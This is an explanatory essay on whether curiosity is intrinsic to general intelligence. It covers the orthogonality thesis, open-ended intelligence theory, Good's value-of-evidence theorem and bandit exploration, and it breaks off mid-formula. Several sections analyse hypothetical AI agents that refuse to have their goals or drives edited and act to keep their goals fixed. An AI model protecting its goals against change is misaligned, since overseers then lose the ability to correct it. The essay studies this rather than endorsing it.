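# Curiosity, compression progress and open-ended learning as built-in drives of general intelligence

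## What it would mean for curiosity to be built into intelligence

Curiosity is a tendency to seek information that has no immediate practical use. Psychologists study it in children and animals, engineers write versions of it into learning programs, and several schools of theorists hold that it is part of intelligence itself. These theorists think every general learner has a drive to learn. A general learner is a system that can learn to act well in many environments, including ones its makers never planned for.

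That view conflicts with Nick Bostrom's influential thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the values that we should not assume a superintelligence will have. On his account, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. Critics answer that real learners are not like that. One reader who replied to the forum post *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* granted that a superintelligence could plan to act curiously without a curiosity drive, but asked how it would become superintelligent in the first place. In this reader's view, a curiosity drive supplies the extra reward that lets a learner improve itself through free play. Other critics argue from theory. Proponents of open-ended intelligence deny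 that an intelligent system has fixed goals, and Jürgen Schmidhuber derives curiosity from compression progress, the number of bits a learner saves in encoding its past when its model improves.

Much of this disagreement turns on what "built in" means.

### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Someone who studies Portuguese to get a job in Lisbon has an instrumental goal and will probably stop if the job falls through, while someone who studies it for the love of languages will carry on.

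Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A good planner can search for effective plans for any aim, so Bostrom concludes that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis. He says "almost" because a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a self-modifying mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In 2012 Bostrom called such constraints weak. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that his later statement of the thesis leaves out the word "weak".

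In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis because he thinks the literal version is false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple any agent that had them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that a highly intelligent agent can exist with more or less any other goal.

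Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the thesis in a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that if making paperclips is a tractable problem, then some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special defect or contortion in its design. If aliens offered humanity vast wealth for every paperclip, people would find no particular intellectual difficulty in the work, and under the strong form an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do at least as well as the people working for pay. Both forms are claims that some such agent exists, so an architecture that accepts only certain goals refutes neither. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design whose goals can only be functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal.

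Curiosity is a bigger problem for the strong form. If incurious general learners were possible but always bad at learning, the weak form would hold and the strong form would fail. How bad they would have to be depends on the standard used. In the discussion beneath the Arbital entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could reach about 95 per cent of the cognitive efficiency of any rival with equal resources. Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap shrinks towards zero as systems grow more sophisticated. A learner that lost 5 per cent of its efficiency because it lacked curiosity would meet Yudkowsky's standard but might well fail Christiano's.

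### Investigation without a taste for it

Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal, so many intelligent agents will pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Gathering information falls under thinking better, since an agent that knows more usually makes better decisions.

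Defenders of orthogonality can therefore answer the charge that an incurious machine would neglect science. Arbital imagines a critic who says that a paperclip maximiser without pure curiosity would ignore electromagnetism and fall behind. The critic is then claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the machine does. If the machine is at least as good as the critic at judging which research will later help it make paperclips, it will study electromagnetism.

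Bostrom also describes limits to the instrumental reason. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Learning takes time and storage, and an agent might even have the final goal of staying ignorant of certain facts. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

### A small example in numbers

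The terms for stating this precisely come from information theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward. An agent chooses actions, and its environment is everything it acts on and observes. The reward is a number the agent receives after acting. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what it has observed so far, and learning means changing the policy to increase expected total reward. An agent that reasons with probabilities also has a prior, its beliefs before an observation, and a posterior, its beliefs afterwards.

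Take a robot in front of two doors. Behind one of them is a prize worth 1 unit of reward, and the robot's prior gives each door a probability of 0.5. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For two equally likely doors it comes to exactly 1 bit. The robot has a sensor that names the correct door nine times in ten. The sensor reads "left", the posterior becomes 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Information gain is how far an observation moves the beliefs, measured as the divergence of the posterior q from the prior p:

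Σ q log₂(q/p)

Here the gain is 0.53 bits, the same as the fall in entropy, but the two quantities can differ. Suppose the robot takes a second, independent reading and the sensor reads "right". The beliefs return to 0.5 each and entropy rises back to 1 bit, yet the information gain is 0.74 bits because the beliefs changed a lot. A designer who rewards certainty would therefore penalise the robot for the second reading, while one who rewards information gain would give it a large reward.

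The value of information, which neither number measures, is the expected reward from the best decision with the information minus the expected reward from the best decision without it. Choosing a door blindly earns 0.5 on average and choosing after one reading earns 0.9, so the reading is worth 0.4. Suppose the robot also has a perfect sensor for a lamp in a sealed room, and the lamp is on or off with equal probability and has no bearing on anything the robot will ever do. The lamp sensor delivers a full bit, nearly twice what the door sensor gives, but its value is zero. Bostrom states in a footnote that information that will never affect a decision has no value to the agent, assuming the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake.

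### Four things curiosity could be

Knowledge might be one of the robot's final goals. It would then want to know about the lamp even if the knowledge had no use.

Or a designer might have added an intrinsic reward, computed from the robot's own learning or surprise, to the reward for finding the prize. Evolution did something comparable in animals. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses how much machinery human curiosity involves: an impulse to investigate, pleasure in the answer, and admiration for curiosity itself. An engineer could build in the impulse without the other two.

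Curiosity might also be purely a means to other goals. The robot estimates how much a reading would help with those goals and takes it if the benefit outweighs the resources used, but does not value the information for its own sake. The supplement describes this as the most likely way for a superintelligence to fill the role that curiosity plays in people, but not as certain.

Finally, exploration heuristics are simple rules that make an agent try things without calculating what the information is worth. One of the crudest is to pick a random action some small fraction of the time. Such a rule doesn't involve any liking for novelty, and careful exploration doesn't require that or boredom either. The supplement gives the textbook case of a row of levers with unknown payouts and too little time to pull them all. A good strategy is to sample some levers, build a model of how much they vary,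 and then pull one lever until time runs out.

People easily confuse these readings. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* warns in particular against moving from the premise that an AI must do the things curiosity makes humans do to the conclusion that it will care about curiosity for its own sake. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion needs a separate argument.

### Two tests

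The payment test is whether the agent gives something up for information that cannot change any of its decisions. If the robot must give up 0.1 for each reading and wants only the prize, it will take a door reading but refuse a lamp reading. The self-editing test is whether the agent would keep its drive if it could rewrite itself and knew that the drive no longer helped with anything else it wanted.

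| What curiosity is | Pays to learn about the lamp? | Keeps the drive when free to delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| A final goal | Yes, if knowing is worth more to it than the price | Yes |
| A reward the designer adds | Yes, while the bonus exceeds the price | Only if the agent has come to want the bonus itself |
| A means to other goals | No | No; there is no separate drive to keep |
| An exploration heuristic | Sometimes, when the rule happens to fire | No |

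The right-hand column rests on an old thought experiment, which Arbital retells. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would judge it by his current wishes. An agent with knowledge as a final goal would likewise refuse to have its curiosity deleted, because it would foresee learning less. The same reasoning applies to adding curiosity. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement suggests that, to an agent that already calculates the value of information, a pill for curiosity would look like a pill that makes people delight in opening car doors. The supplement also suggests that an AI that started out with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. A footnote limits this prediction to AIs that have no preference for doing things the emotional way, so it does not cover an AI that has curiosity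 as a final goal.

Both tests are hard to run. A robot that gives up 0.1 to learn about the lamp may do so only because it suspects that the lamp matters. In the supplement's example, an odd patch of dirt turns out to hide treasure. A calculating agent could notice that useless-looking facts sometimes prove useful, and check such patches whenever checking takes little effort. To rule this out, an experimenter has to offer the information when the agent knows it has no decisions left to make. Refusal is ambiguous as well, since a robot that values a bit of knowledge at 0.05 is curious but still won't give up 0.1 for it. A fair test of self-editing must first remove the other reasons an agent might have for altering a final goal. Bostrom lists several, including the resources needed to store the goal and the impression it makes on others. Most experimental agents cannot rewrite their own rewards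 anyway, so the designer decides whether to change them.

### How much the claim covers

"General learners are curious" can mean that every possible general learner is curious, that most of the ones people are likely to build would be, or that some could be. Almost nobody disputes the third reading. Humans are general learners and are curious, and Bostrom accepts that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values scientific curiosity.

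A single incurious general learner would refute the universal claim. Armstrong's candidate is AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer can run AIXI, so he extends the argument to physical agents with a thought experiment. An agent with AIXI's unlimited resources and some goal G is given the task of designing the best real-world agent for achieving G. If it can succeed, a real agent with goal G can exist. A critic could reasonably reply that the best design under real limits might include a curiosity drive. But the unlimited designer would include that drive for the sake of G, and would have every reason to keep it from overriding G. The reply therefore supports curiosity as a component of intelligent agents, but offers little support for the idea that it must be their ruling goal.

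One incurious design would not refute the middle claim, that curiosity arises by default, because it would not show what engineers will find easiest to build. The reader who asked how a superintelligence becomes superintelligent expects curiosity drives by default unless developers work quite hard to avoid them. Another reader, commenting on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, thinks curiosity is useful only when the environment has novelty that the learner can exploit, and the learner has a memory and lives long enough for learning to be worth the effort. Some of those conditions don't apply to machines that pool their experience and copy their trained networks. A fleet of robots could even explore by having each robot act on a single hypothesis until it succeeds or is wrecked, so that the group learns although no robot is curious. The default could therefore fail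 to hold, but we would need experiments to find out how often it does.

### When curiosity would contradict orthogonality

Even if every intelligent mind were curious, the orthogonality thesis might still hold. If curiosity is only a means or a heuristic, it doesn't conflict with the thesis, which is about final goals. If curiosity is a final goal in every mind, a mind could still have other final goals, such as making paperclips, promoting justice or calculating the decimals of pi.

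The significance of built-in curiosity depends on how much room it leaves for other goals. Armstrong names two positions that would contradict his thesis about the superintelligences humans could build. Incompleteness holds that none of these superintelligences could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence holds that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. A curiosity that took priority over everything else would amount to convergence. A faint curiosity would, strictly speaking, rule out Bostrom's machine that values only pi, but it would permit a machine that is the same for most purposes, spending 99 per cent of its effort on pi and the rest on physics.

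In the harder, intermediate cases, curiosity makes some other goals unstable without replacing all of them. Arbital reports, with a caveat about quoting him correctly, that Christiano gives significant probability to roughly this kind of restriction. Only some tractable goals may remain stable when a powerful but limited system reflects on itself, for instance because developers can properly supervise only goals that are direct functions of sense data. He does not single out curiosity, but a reward for information, unlike a goal such as justice, is similar to these goals because the agent computes it from its own observations and beliefs.

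## The philosophical case that intelligence has no fixed goals

The orthogonality thesis pairs a level of intelligence with a final goal, so it assumes that an intelligent system has a final goal. A small group of thinkers, several of them at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, rejects this assumption and holds that minds and their goals develop together and keep changing. If they are right, a superintelligence whose only goal was forever to calculate the decimals of pi would be a rare anomaly, if it could exist at all.

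The main statement of the view comes from Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*. Open-ended intelligence is their name for the process that forms agents and the goals those agents have. (Open-endedness in machine learning is a different idea, about systems that keep producing things both new and learnable.)

### What the usual definition assumes

Weinbaum and Veitas start from a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from dozens of earlier ones, which is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter think of this in terms of reinforcement learning, so an agent counts as more intelligent the more reward it can earn across many environments.

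Drawing this loop already requires an agent with some capacity to learn, a boundary around it, an environment outside the boundary, and a goal. The goal has to come first because a state of the world is good or bad only relative to something the agent is after, so the environment doesn't supply rewards by itself.

Weinbaum and Veitas object that this account leaves out most of what intelligence involves. Intelligent agents have to evolve or develop, and that process may itself involve intelligence. An agent in the loop can learn how its environment behaves but cannot change what kind of environment it is. This excludes cases where two agents meet without knowing each other's goals, and those goals become definite only as the agents interact. Most importantly, setting a goal means posing a problem. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that general intelligence begins earlier, with forming problems, and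 that a system limited to problems someone else has posed can hardly be fully general.

I think they are right that the definition takes the agent as given. I am less sure that this is a fault, since Legg and Hutter wanted a way to compare finished agents. Leaving out how an agent came to have its goals matters for orthogonality only if that history affects whether the agent can keep them.

### Why there can be no universal goal

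One could try to repair the definition by making the goal as general as the learning. Hutter's AIXI starts from a universal prior, which assigns some probability to every environment a computer could simulate. The repair would add a universal goal that covers every possible goal.

Weinbaum and Veitas call this absurd, because whatever the agent did for one part of the universal goal would harm another part. For any goal that gives an outcome the score U, an opposite goal gives it −U. An agent that weighted all goals equally would score every outcome at zero and have no reason to do anything, so an agent must favor some goals over others to act.

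This is a good argument against a universal goal, but Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence doesn't require one. The definition concerns the range of goals an agent could serve, and a taxi driver can reach any address in the city without wanting to be at all of them. Bostrom could accept the whole argument, because it implies that an agent must have some partial set of goals but doesn't settle which goals those are or how long they last.

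### Individuation

Weinbaum and Veitas draw on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon to explain where agents come from. They argue that Western thought since Aristotle has treated finished individuals as basic and explained each new one in terms of others. Simondon instead started from the process that forms individuals, which he called individuation.

His simplest picture of it is a crystal growing in a saturated liquid, which *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2014) quotes at length. Each layer of molecules organises the next, so the crystal's structure guides its growth and the growth adds structure. A crystal in a closed jar eventually stops growing, but a living thing never finishes developing. It is metastable, meaning that it has settled for now but still contains tensions that could set it moving again. Two people in the middle of an argument are also metastable.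 They might reach an understanding that shapes all their later dealings, or they might come to blows, and nobody can deduce the outcome from what they thought at the start.

Weinbaum and Veitas take from Gilles Deleuze, a philosopher who drew on Simondon, the idea that individuals are assemblages whose parts keep some independence. For example, a body's tissues can turn cancerous, and surgeons can replace its joints and kidneys with artificial ones. An individual can therefore pass through a series of organisations, each sharing most of its parts with the one before, until the latest has little in common with the first. They call this a fluid identity and think most real individuals have one.

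### An infant making sense of things

Individuation in a mind takes the form of sense-making, which means drawing the distinctions through which the mind comes to recognize objects, their relations and itself. The term comes from enactive cognitive science, which studies cognition as something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings. Enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo tie sense-making to survival because things have meaning for an organism when they help or threaten it. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that sense-making begins before there is a stable self to protect, and that it can break up a self as well as preserve one.

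Their 2014 paper uses Jean Piaget's stages of infancy as its example. A newborn has reflexes, which it begins to coordinate and repeat. Next it does things to make interesting events happen again. Later it uses one action as a means to another and searches for absent objects. It then experiments with new means, and by about age two it can invent them in imagination. An infant can't have the goal of finding a hidden toy until it has some idea that things exist out of sight, which a newborn lacks.

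The infant example also reveals a weakness in the argument. If a baby tries to bring back interesting events, some events already interest it more than others. Weinbaum and Veitas concede that development starts from "innate values", which in mammals come with equipment such as pain receptors. They add that these values develop alongside everything else, and cite 1994 work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues in which a system acquired new values without supervision when those values predicted behaviour related to innate ones. A value acquired this way looks at first like an instrumental goal. Showing that final goals change would require cases where the new value outlives its usefulness and overrides the old ones. Hunger strikers suggest that this happens in people. But evolution gave the infant its interest in events from the start, so the example does not show that curiosity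 would appear in a learner that began without it.

### A measure with no place for goals

Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a way to measure open-ended intelligence in a population P of interacting parts:

Int(P) = F(I(P), OC(P))

Here I is integration, the sum of the parts' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole. OC is operational complexity, which they describe as the number of distinct behaviours the system can show. They do not specify the function F, but the idea is that an intelligent system balances the two, so that its parts work together without becoming copies of one another.

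If four lamps are each on half the time and switch independently, their integration is 4 − 4 = 0 bits. If they always match, it is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. The paper calculates operational complexity from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing's state reduces uncertainty about another's. The formula averages the mutual information between a group of parts and the rest of the system over all groups of a given size, then adds up the averages for every size up to half the system. Matching lamps score 1 + 1 = 2 bits and independent lamps score zero. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that independent parts have the *highest* operational complexity.

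Weinbaum and Veitas present these formulas as simplified first steps, so the mistake may be easy to fix. It matters more for the question of fixed goals that neither quantity depends on what the system is trying to do. A well-coordinated network of varied machines that made paperclips forever could score as highly as a developing child.

### Goertzel's two aims

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the open-source project OpenCog, turned the theory into an account of motivation in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*. He describes an open-ended intelligence as a system that can keep itself going as an individual and transform itself into something beyond its present reality, with limited resources and in situations it cannot predict. He calls these two aims individuation and self-transcendence. He uses the label G0 for the aim of pursuing both, and G1 for the aim of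 enabling all other systems to do so.

The two aims conflict, because a system that turns into something it could not previously have understood may not survive the change. Goertzel accepts the contradiction and proposes that such systems reason in paraconsistent logic, which allows a statement to be both true and false. He thinks "Future me is the same as past me" is both true and false for anyone who is really growing.

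He argues that no open-ended intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy it. He thinks people find the paperclip maximiser plausible only because they treat a system and its goal as separate parts. He concedes that such a machine may be possible, but he would call it a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence.

The argument from self-destruction applies only once the maximiser has nothing left but itself to turn into paperclips. Until then, it has Bostrom's instrumental reasons to preserve itself and improve its thinking. A machine whose goal was to turn everything except its own hardware into paperclips would never have to destroy itself. Only the requirement of self-transcendence excludes that machine, and Goertzel has made that requirement part of the term's definition.

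### The return of final goals

Goertzel calls G0 the core goal that every open-ended intelligence ultimately aspires toward, and says that other goals tend to be subgoals of its two halves. That makes G0 a final goal in the ordinary sense. He has replaced a free choice of final goals with a pair that every true intelligence shares, which is close to what Armstrong called convergence. He does consider whether a system might need no top-level motives because motives could form and dissolve as it went along, but he thinks this account is incomplete. He offers G1 as suitable for open-ended minds without deriving it from anything, though a system could look after its own growth without caring about anyone else's.

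Weinbaum's doctoral thesis, *Open-Ended Intelligence*, avoids this difficulty. Its abstract describes a kind of intelligence that is "neither purposeful or predictive but rather experimental and productive". In this account, nothing has to want novelty or knowledge, because experimentation produces results and some of them last.

Natural evolution is the clearest case, and Weinbaum and Veitas say that it deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does. Evolution explores on an enormous scale but has no goals. If this is the model, curiosity is neither a final goal nor an instrumental one, and the theory does not support the claim that every general learner has a drive to know. The theory also does not address the orthogonality thesis, which is about agents. A process without purposes can produce agents with very durable ones, such as the hunger that evolution gave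 animals.

### Whether a goal can stay fixed once it has formed

We can't infer much about how long something will last from how it began. A canyon, for example, is hard to shift even though a river carved it slowly and by accident.

Weinbaum and Veitas's own theory allows for lasting goals. They compare the formation of values to the way a price settles in a large market, where it varies from stall to stall until buyers and sellers have exchanged enough information. Once a system regulates a value, they say, the value resists change by definition and becomes part of the system's identity. They treat stable identities as a special case, in which an assemblage has almost crystallised or changes very slowly compared with its surroundings. They believe such cases are in the minority but don't estimate how common they are, and even one superintelligence with a stable identity would be reason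 to worry.

Unlike a crystal, an agent that can plan may foresee a change in its goals and act to prevent it, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. Anyone who argues that goals must drift has to explain why this kind of protection would fail.

Goertzel's essay contains the beginnings of an explanation. He writes that as a system learns, its concepts, including its idea of itself, may shift gradually and then quite suddenly. Because goals are made of concepts, a machine that set out to make paperclips with a child's notion of a solid object might find, after its understanding of physics changed radically, that several new goals were equally good translations of the old one. It could want to keep its goal without knowing what that would mean. I find this the most promising argument for the open-ended view, partly because it doesn't rely on any special definition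 of intelligence.

According to Arbital, if an agent had special trouble making sure that it kept pursuing goals other than kindness to all sapient life, this would contradict the intuitive claim of orthogonality. But conceptual change threatens all goals, including kindness, curiosity and making paperclips. If it made them all drift, no particular goal would benefit, and an AI that began with a love of knowledge might lose that too.

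### A rogue process with the same powers

Some philosophers define intelligence so that it includes having reasonable ends. Arbital calls these "thick" definitions and replies that they make no practical difference. If a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, refusing to call it intelligent does not reduce what it can do. Goertzel's comparison with an atom bomb supports the same objection to his own view, because a bomb's lack of intelligence does not make anyone feel safer.

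This reply has less force against Weinbaum and Veitas, who call open-ended intelligence "complementary" to the goal-directed kind and don't claim that goal-directed systems are weak. But their theory therefore gives no reason to rule out a powerful optimiser with a fixed goal. To rule one out, a critic would have to show that holding on to a goal makes a system less capable, which is a claim about performance that no definition can establish.

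In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) imagines two rival AIs. One will build any successor it can think of, while the other insists on a successor that continues its own identity and goals. The first should win, he argues, because it has more designs to choose from. How much the second loses depends on how hard it is to check that a successor shares its goal. If checking is easy, it can still change everything else about the design. If checking is very hard, because of the trouble with concepts or for some other reason, the handicap could be serious. The winners would also behave rather uniformly, since they would all build powerful successors. In any case, Goertzel doubts that a simple contest between powerful AIs is likely.

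Goertzel's other answers are about probability. Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Goertzel replies that thermodynamics in principle allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao. He adds that real AIs will grow out of systems that people build, use and teach, rather than being picked at random from the space of possible minds. That is a good reason not to infer "likely" from "possible". But the chicken is a poor comparison, because it would take an absurd coincidence among molecules, whereas a programmer can write down a goal on purpose. Goertzel says that OpenCog itself has explicit, formal goals.

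He expects those goals to guide the system without controlling it. Other processes inside it may help redefine them, and the goals its programmers chose may only get it started. He points out that human goals shift constantly and have limited influence on what people do. All of this is plausible, but the question at issue is whether it carries over from people to a machine built to protect its goals.

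In the later essay, Goertzel also suggests that if the universe tends to favour the growth of open-ended minds, this tendency works like an immune system against paperclip maximisers. The argument depends entirely on that premise. In a talk abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he calls the open-ended conception of superintelligence both more desirable and more realistic. Someone could agree that it is more desirable and still worry a great deal that it is not more realistic.

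### What argument can settle without experiments

Weinbaum and Veitas's conceptual argument exposes an assumption in the standard definition of intelligence, which describes agents as having fixed goals. That definition alone is not a reason to conclude that superintelligences will have fixed goals. The same is true of concluding that they will transcend themselves because a definition of intelligence includes self-transcendence.

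Arbital notes that researchers can write down formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that pursue any given goal, which is enough to refute the claim that no possible agent has a fixed goal. The simplest of these agents cannot modify themselves, so Arbital grants that their formulas alone would leave open whether self-reflection might change an agent's goal.

We cannot learn from argument alone how often real learners, with limited computing power and changing concepts, keep the goals they start with, or what they lose by keeping them. To find out, someone has to build a learner with a known goal, let it revise its concepts and its own design, and compare it with a similar learner whose goals are free to change. In 2015, Weinbaum and Veitas listed a working simulation among their open problems, along with the question of whether truly open-ended systems are practically possible.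 Veitas (2019) set out to design a computational model in *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*. According to *PhD defense Kabir Veitas "Synthetic Cognitive Development"*, the announcement of his public defence, the model combines an actor model, in which independent programs exchange messages, with a method for moving through a network of links. It is meant to produce intelligent behaviour from interactions without a goal specified in advance. Success would show that intelligence can begin without a goal, but someone would still need to compare such a system with a learner that keeps its goal.

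Open-ended systems also face a practical obstacle to becoming the normal kind of AI. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that it is very hard to foresee what purpose such a system will serve, and therefore hard to put it to use. Companies that pay for AI generally want it to do something in particular. Weinbaum and Veitas suggest looking at hybrids of the goal-directed and open-ended approaches, but a hybrid might well keep whatever goal its owners gave it.

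## Why any goal-directed learner has reason to explore

An AI that keeps the goal its owners gave it still has a reason to learn. If it can look at some evidence without giving anything up, it will do at least as well on average by looking before it chooses, whatever its goal. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse. You could estimate its chances from the single fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything you know about the race. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, why prefer to bet using the one based on more evidence? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier answers much like Good's. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson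 published a related argument in 1931.

### Good's theorem

Take an agent that has to choose one of several acts and can first run a free experiment. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and it picks the act with the highest expected utility. Write P(E) for the probability that the experiment has result E, and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A given that result. An agent that decides now can expect

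max over A of [ Σ P(E) · EU(A | E) ]

An agent that runs the experiment and then decides can expect

Σ P(E) · [ max over A of EU(A | E) ]

Good's theorem is that the second quantity is never smaller than the first. Let A* be the act that looks best now. Whatever the result, the agent can still choose A*, so its best choice after result E is worth at least EU(A* | E). Averaged over all the results, EU(A* | E) equals what A* was worth before the experiment. The two quantities are equal only when A* would still be a best choice after every possible result. No reading from the lamp in the sealed room could change which door the robot with two doors opened, so the lamp was worth nothing to it.

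*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin picks the urn, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. An agent that knows nothing more should bet, and expects to gain 1. If it can first find out which urn the coin picked, it will bet only when that is the black one, and expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the information is worth 0.5. The guarantee covers only the average, though, because an agent that learns it is facing the white urn expects 0, down from 1.

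### When an agent should refuse to look

Evidence is rarely free. The difference between Good's two quantities is the value of the information, and an agent should give up no more than that to get it. For evidence to count as free, knowing the answer must also not spoil anything. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary would reveal the villain and ruin the novel, so a sensible reader wouldn't read it.

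An agent can also do better by staying ignorant when others predict its choices. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would choose without evidence, and has put $1 in that box. If you choose without evidence, you are sure to get the dollar. Someone then offers you a note about which box holds the dollar, and you believe the note is 90% likely to be correct. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings will fall to 90 cents. Schwarz assumes here that agents judge acts by their causal effects.

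The theorem also assumes that an agent can tell what its own evidence is. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* adapts an example about an unmarked clock whose hand points to 1, 2, 3 or 4. From a distance, you can narrow the position down to the true one and its two neighbours, but you can't tell which of the three is in the middle. You may bet that the number is odd or that it is even, winning 40 cents or losing 60. If the hand is at 2, you look, conclude that it is at 1, 2 or 3, bet on odd and lose. Looking guarantees a loss like this at every position, while someone who doesn't look has no reason to bet. A robot that could inspect its own evidence would avoid this loss, because it could infer from the belief "1, 2 or 3" that the hand is at 2, the only position that produces that belief.

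Some exceptions to the value of free evidence come from changing the rules of belief or choice. Bradley and Steele consider an agent with imprecise beliefs, represented by a set of probabilities. A fair coin picks one of two urns, and the agent can bet that a marble drawn from it will be black. The agent knows that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black and ten white, but it has no idea how they are divided. Before it learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black is exactly 0.5 and the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its worst case would then refuse the bet and get nothing, so it would pay almost 1 to avoid finding out which urn was picked. Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive decision rule, under which an agent may pay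 to avoid free evidence but never has to.

Risk-averse agents can have a similar problem. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, giving less weight to the unlikely ones. Ye describes such an agent choosing between a fairly safe lottery, worth 0.28 by its own measure, and a riskier one, worth 0.14. It could first find out whether both lotteries will pay nothing. If it learned that they wouldn't, it would switch to the riskier lottery, which it now rates as worse, so it would rather not know. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that looking for evidence is irrational when the risk of being misled outweighs the likely gains.

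Ye proposes a repair. More evidence gives an agent more plans to choose from, including the plan of ignoring the evidence. An agent that is certain to stick to whichever plan looked best beforehand therefore can't lose by having more evidence, but few agents can be certain of that. These exceptions are all reasons not to seek evidence, so they don't support the view that every general learner must want as much of it as possible.

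### Two arms

Agents often have to learn by acting, and an action that teaches them something may bring less reward than the alternative. The standard model of this is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Suppose a machine has two arms. Arm A pays 0.6 on every pull. Arm B pays either 1 or nothing. It is equally likely to be a good arm, which pays with probability 0.9, or a bad arm, which pays with probability 0.1, so B pays 0.5 on average.

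With one pull left, the agent should choose A, because 0.6 is more than 0.5 and it will have no chance to use anything it learns about B.

With two pulls left, it should try B first. It expects 0.5 from that pull, and then one of two things happens:

- B pays. The probability that B is the good arm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and another pull of B is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent stays with B.
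- B doesn't pay. The probability that B is good falls to 0.1, and another pull is worth only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The agent switches to A and gets 0.6.

Both results are equally likely, so the second pull is worth 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.71 on average. Trying B first is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 in total, against 1.20 for pulling A twice. The agent gives up 0.1 on the first pull and gains 0.11 on the second. If the casino charged an extra 0.02 to try B, pulling A twice would be better.

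The information is more valuable the longer the agent can use it. If the agent tries B once and then commits to whichever arm looks better, its expected total over ten pulls is 0.5 + 9 × 0.71 = 6.89, against 6.00 for A alone. The best plan yields slightly more, because an agent that stays with B can still switch to A after later failures.

| Pulls left | Always A | Try B once, then commit | Best plan |
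|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.34 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.89 | 7.04 |

Under the best plan for ten pulls, an agent whose first try at B fails never tries B again. There is still a one in ten chance that B is the good arm and much better than A, but a second try would lose 0.42 in reward on average, and the nine remaining pulls are too few to recover that. A second try is worth making only if at least 21 pulls are left.

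### Planning over beliefs

The same reasoning works for longer and more complicated problems if the agent treats its own beliefs as part of the state. In an ordinary decision process, the state describes the world, and the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each new state. In a Bayes-adaptive decision process, the agent doesn't know those probabilities, so the state also includes its current beliefs about them. For example, "B has never been tried" and "B has been tried once and given a reward" are different states, and pulling B can move the agent from the first to the second.

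For a bandit with n pulls left and beliefs b, the value of the best plan is

V(n, b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) · V(n − 1, b′) ]

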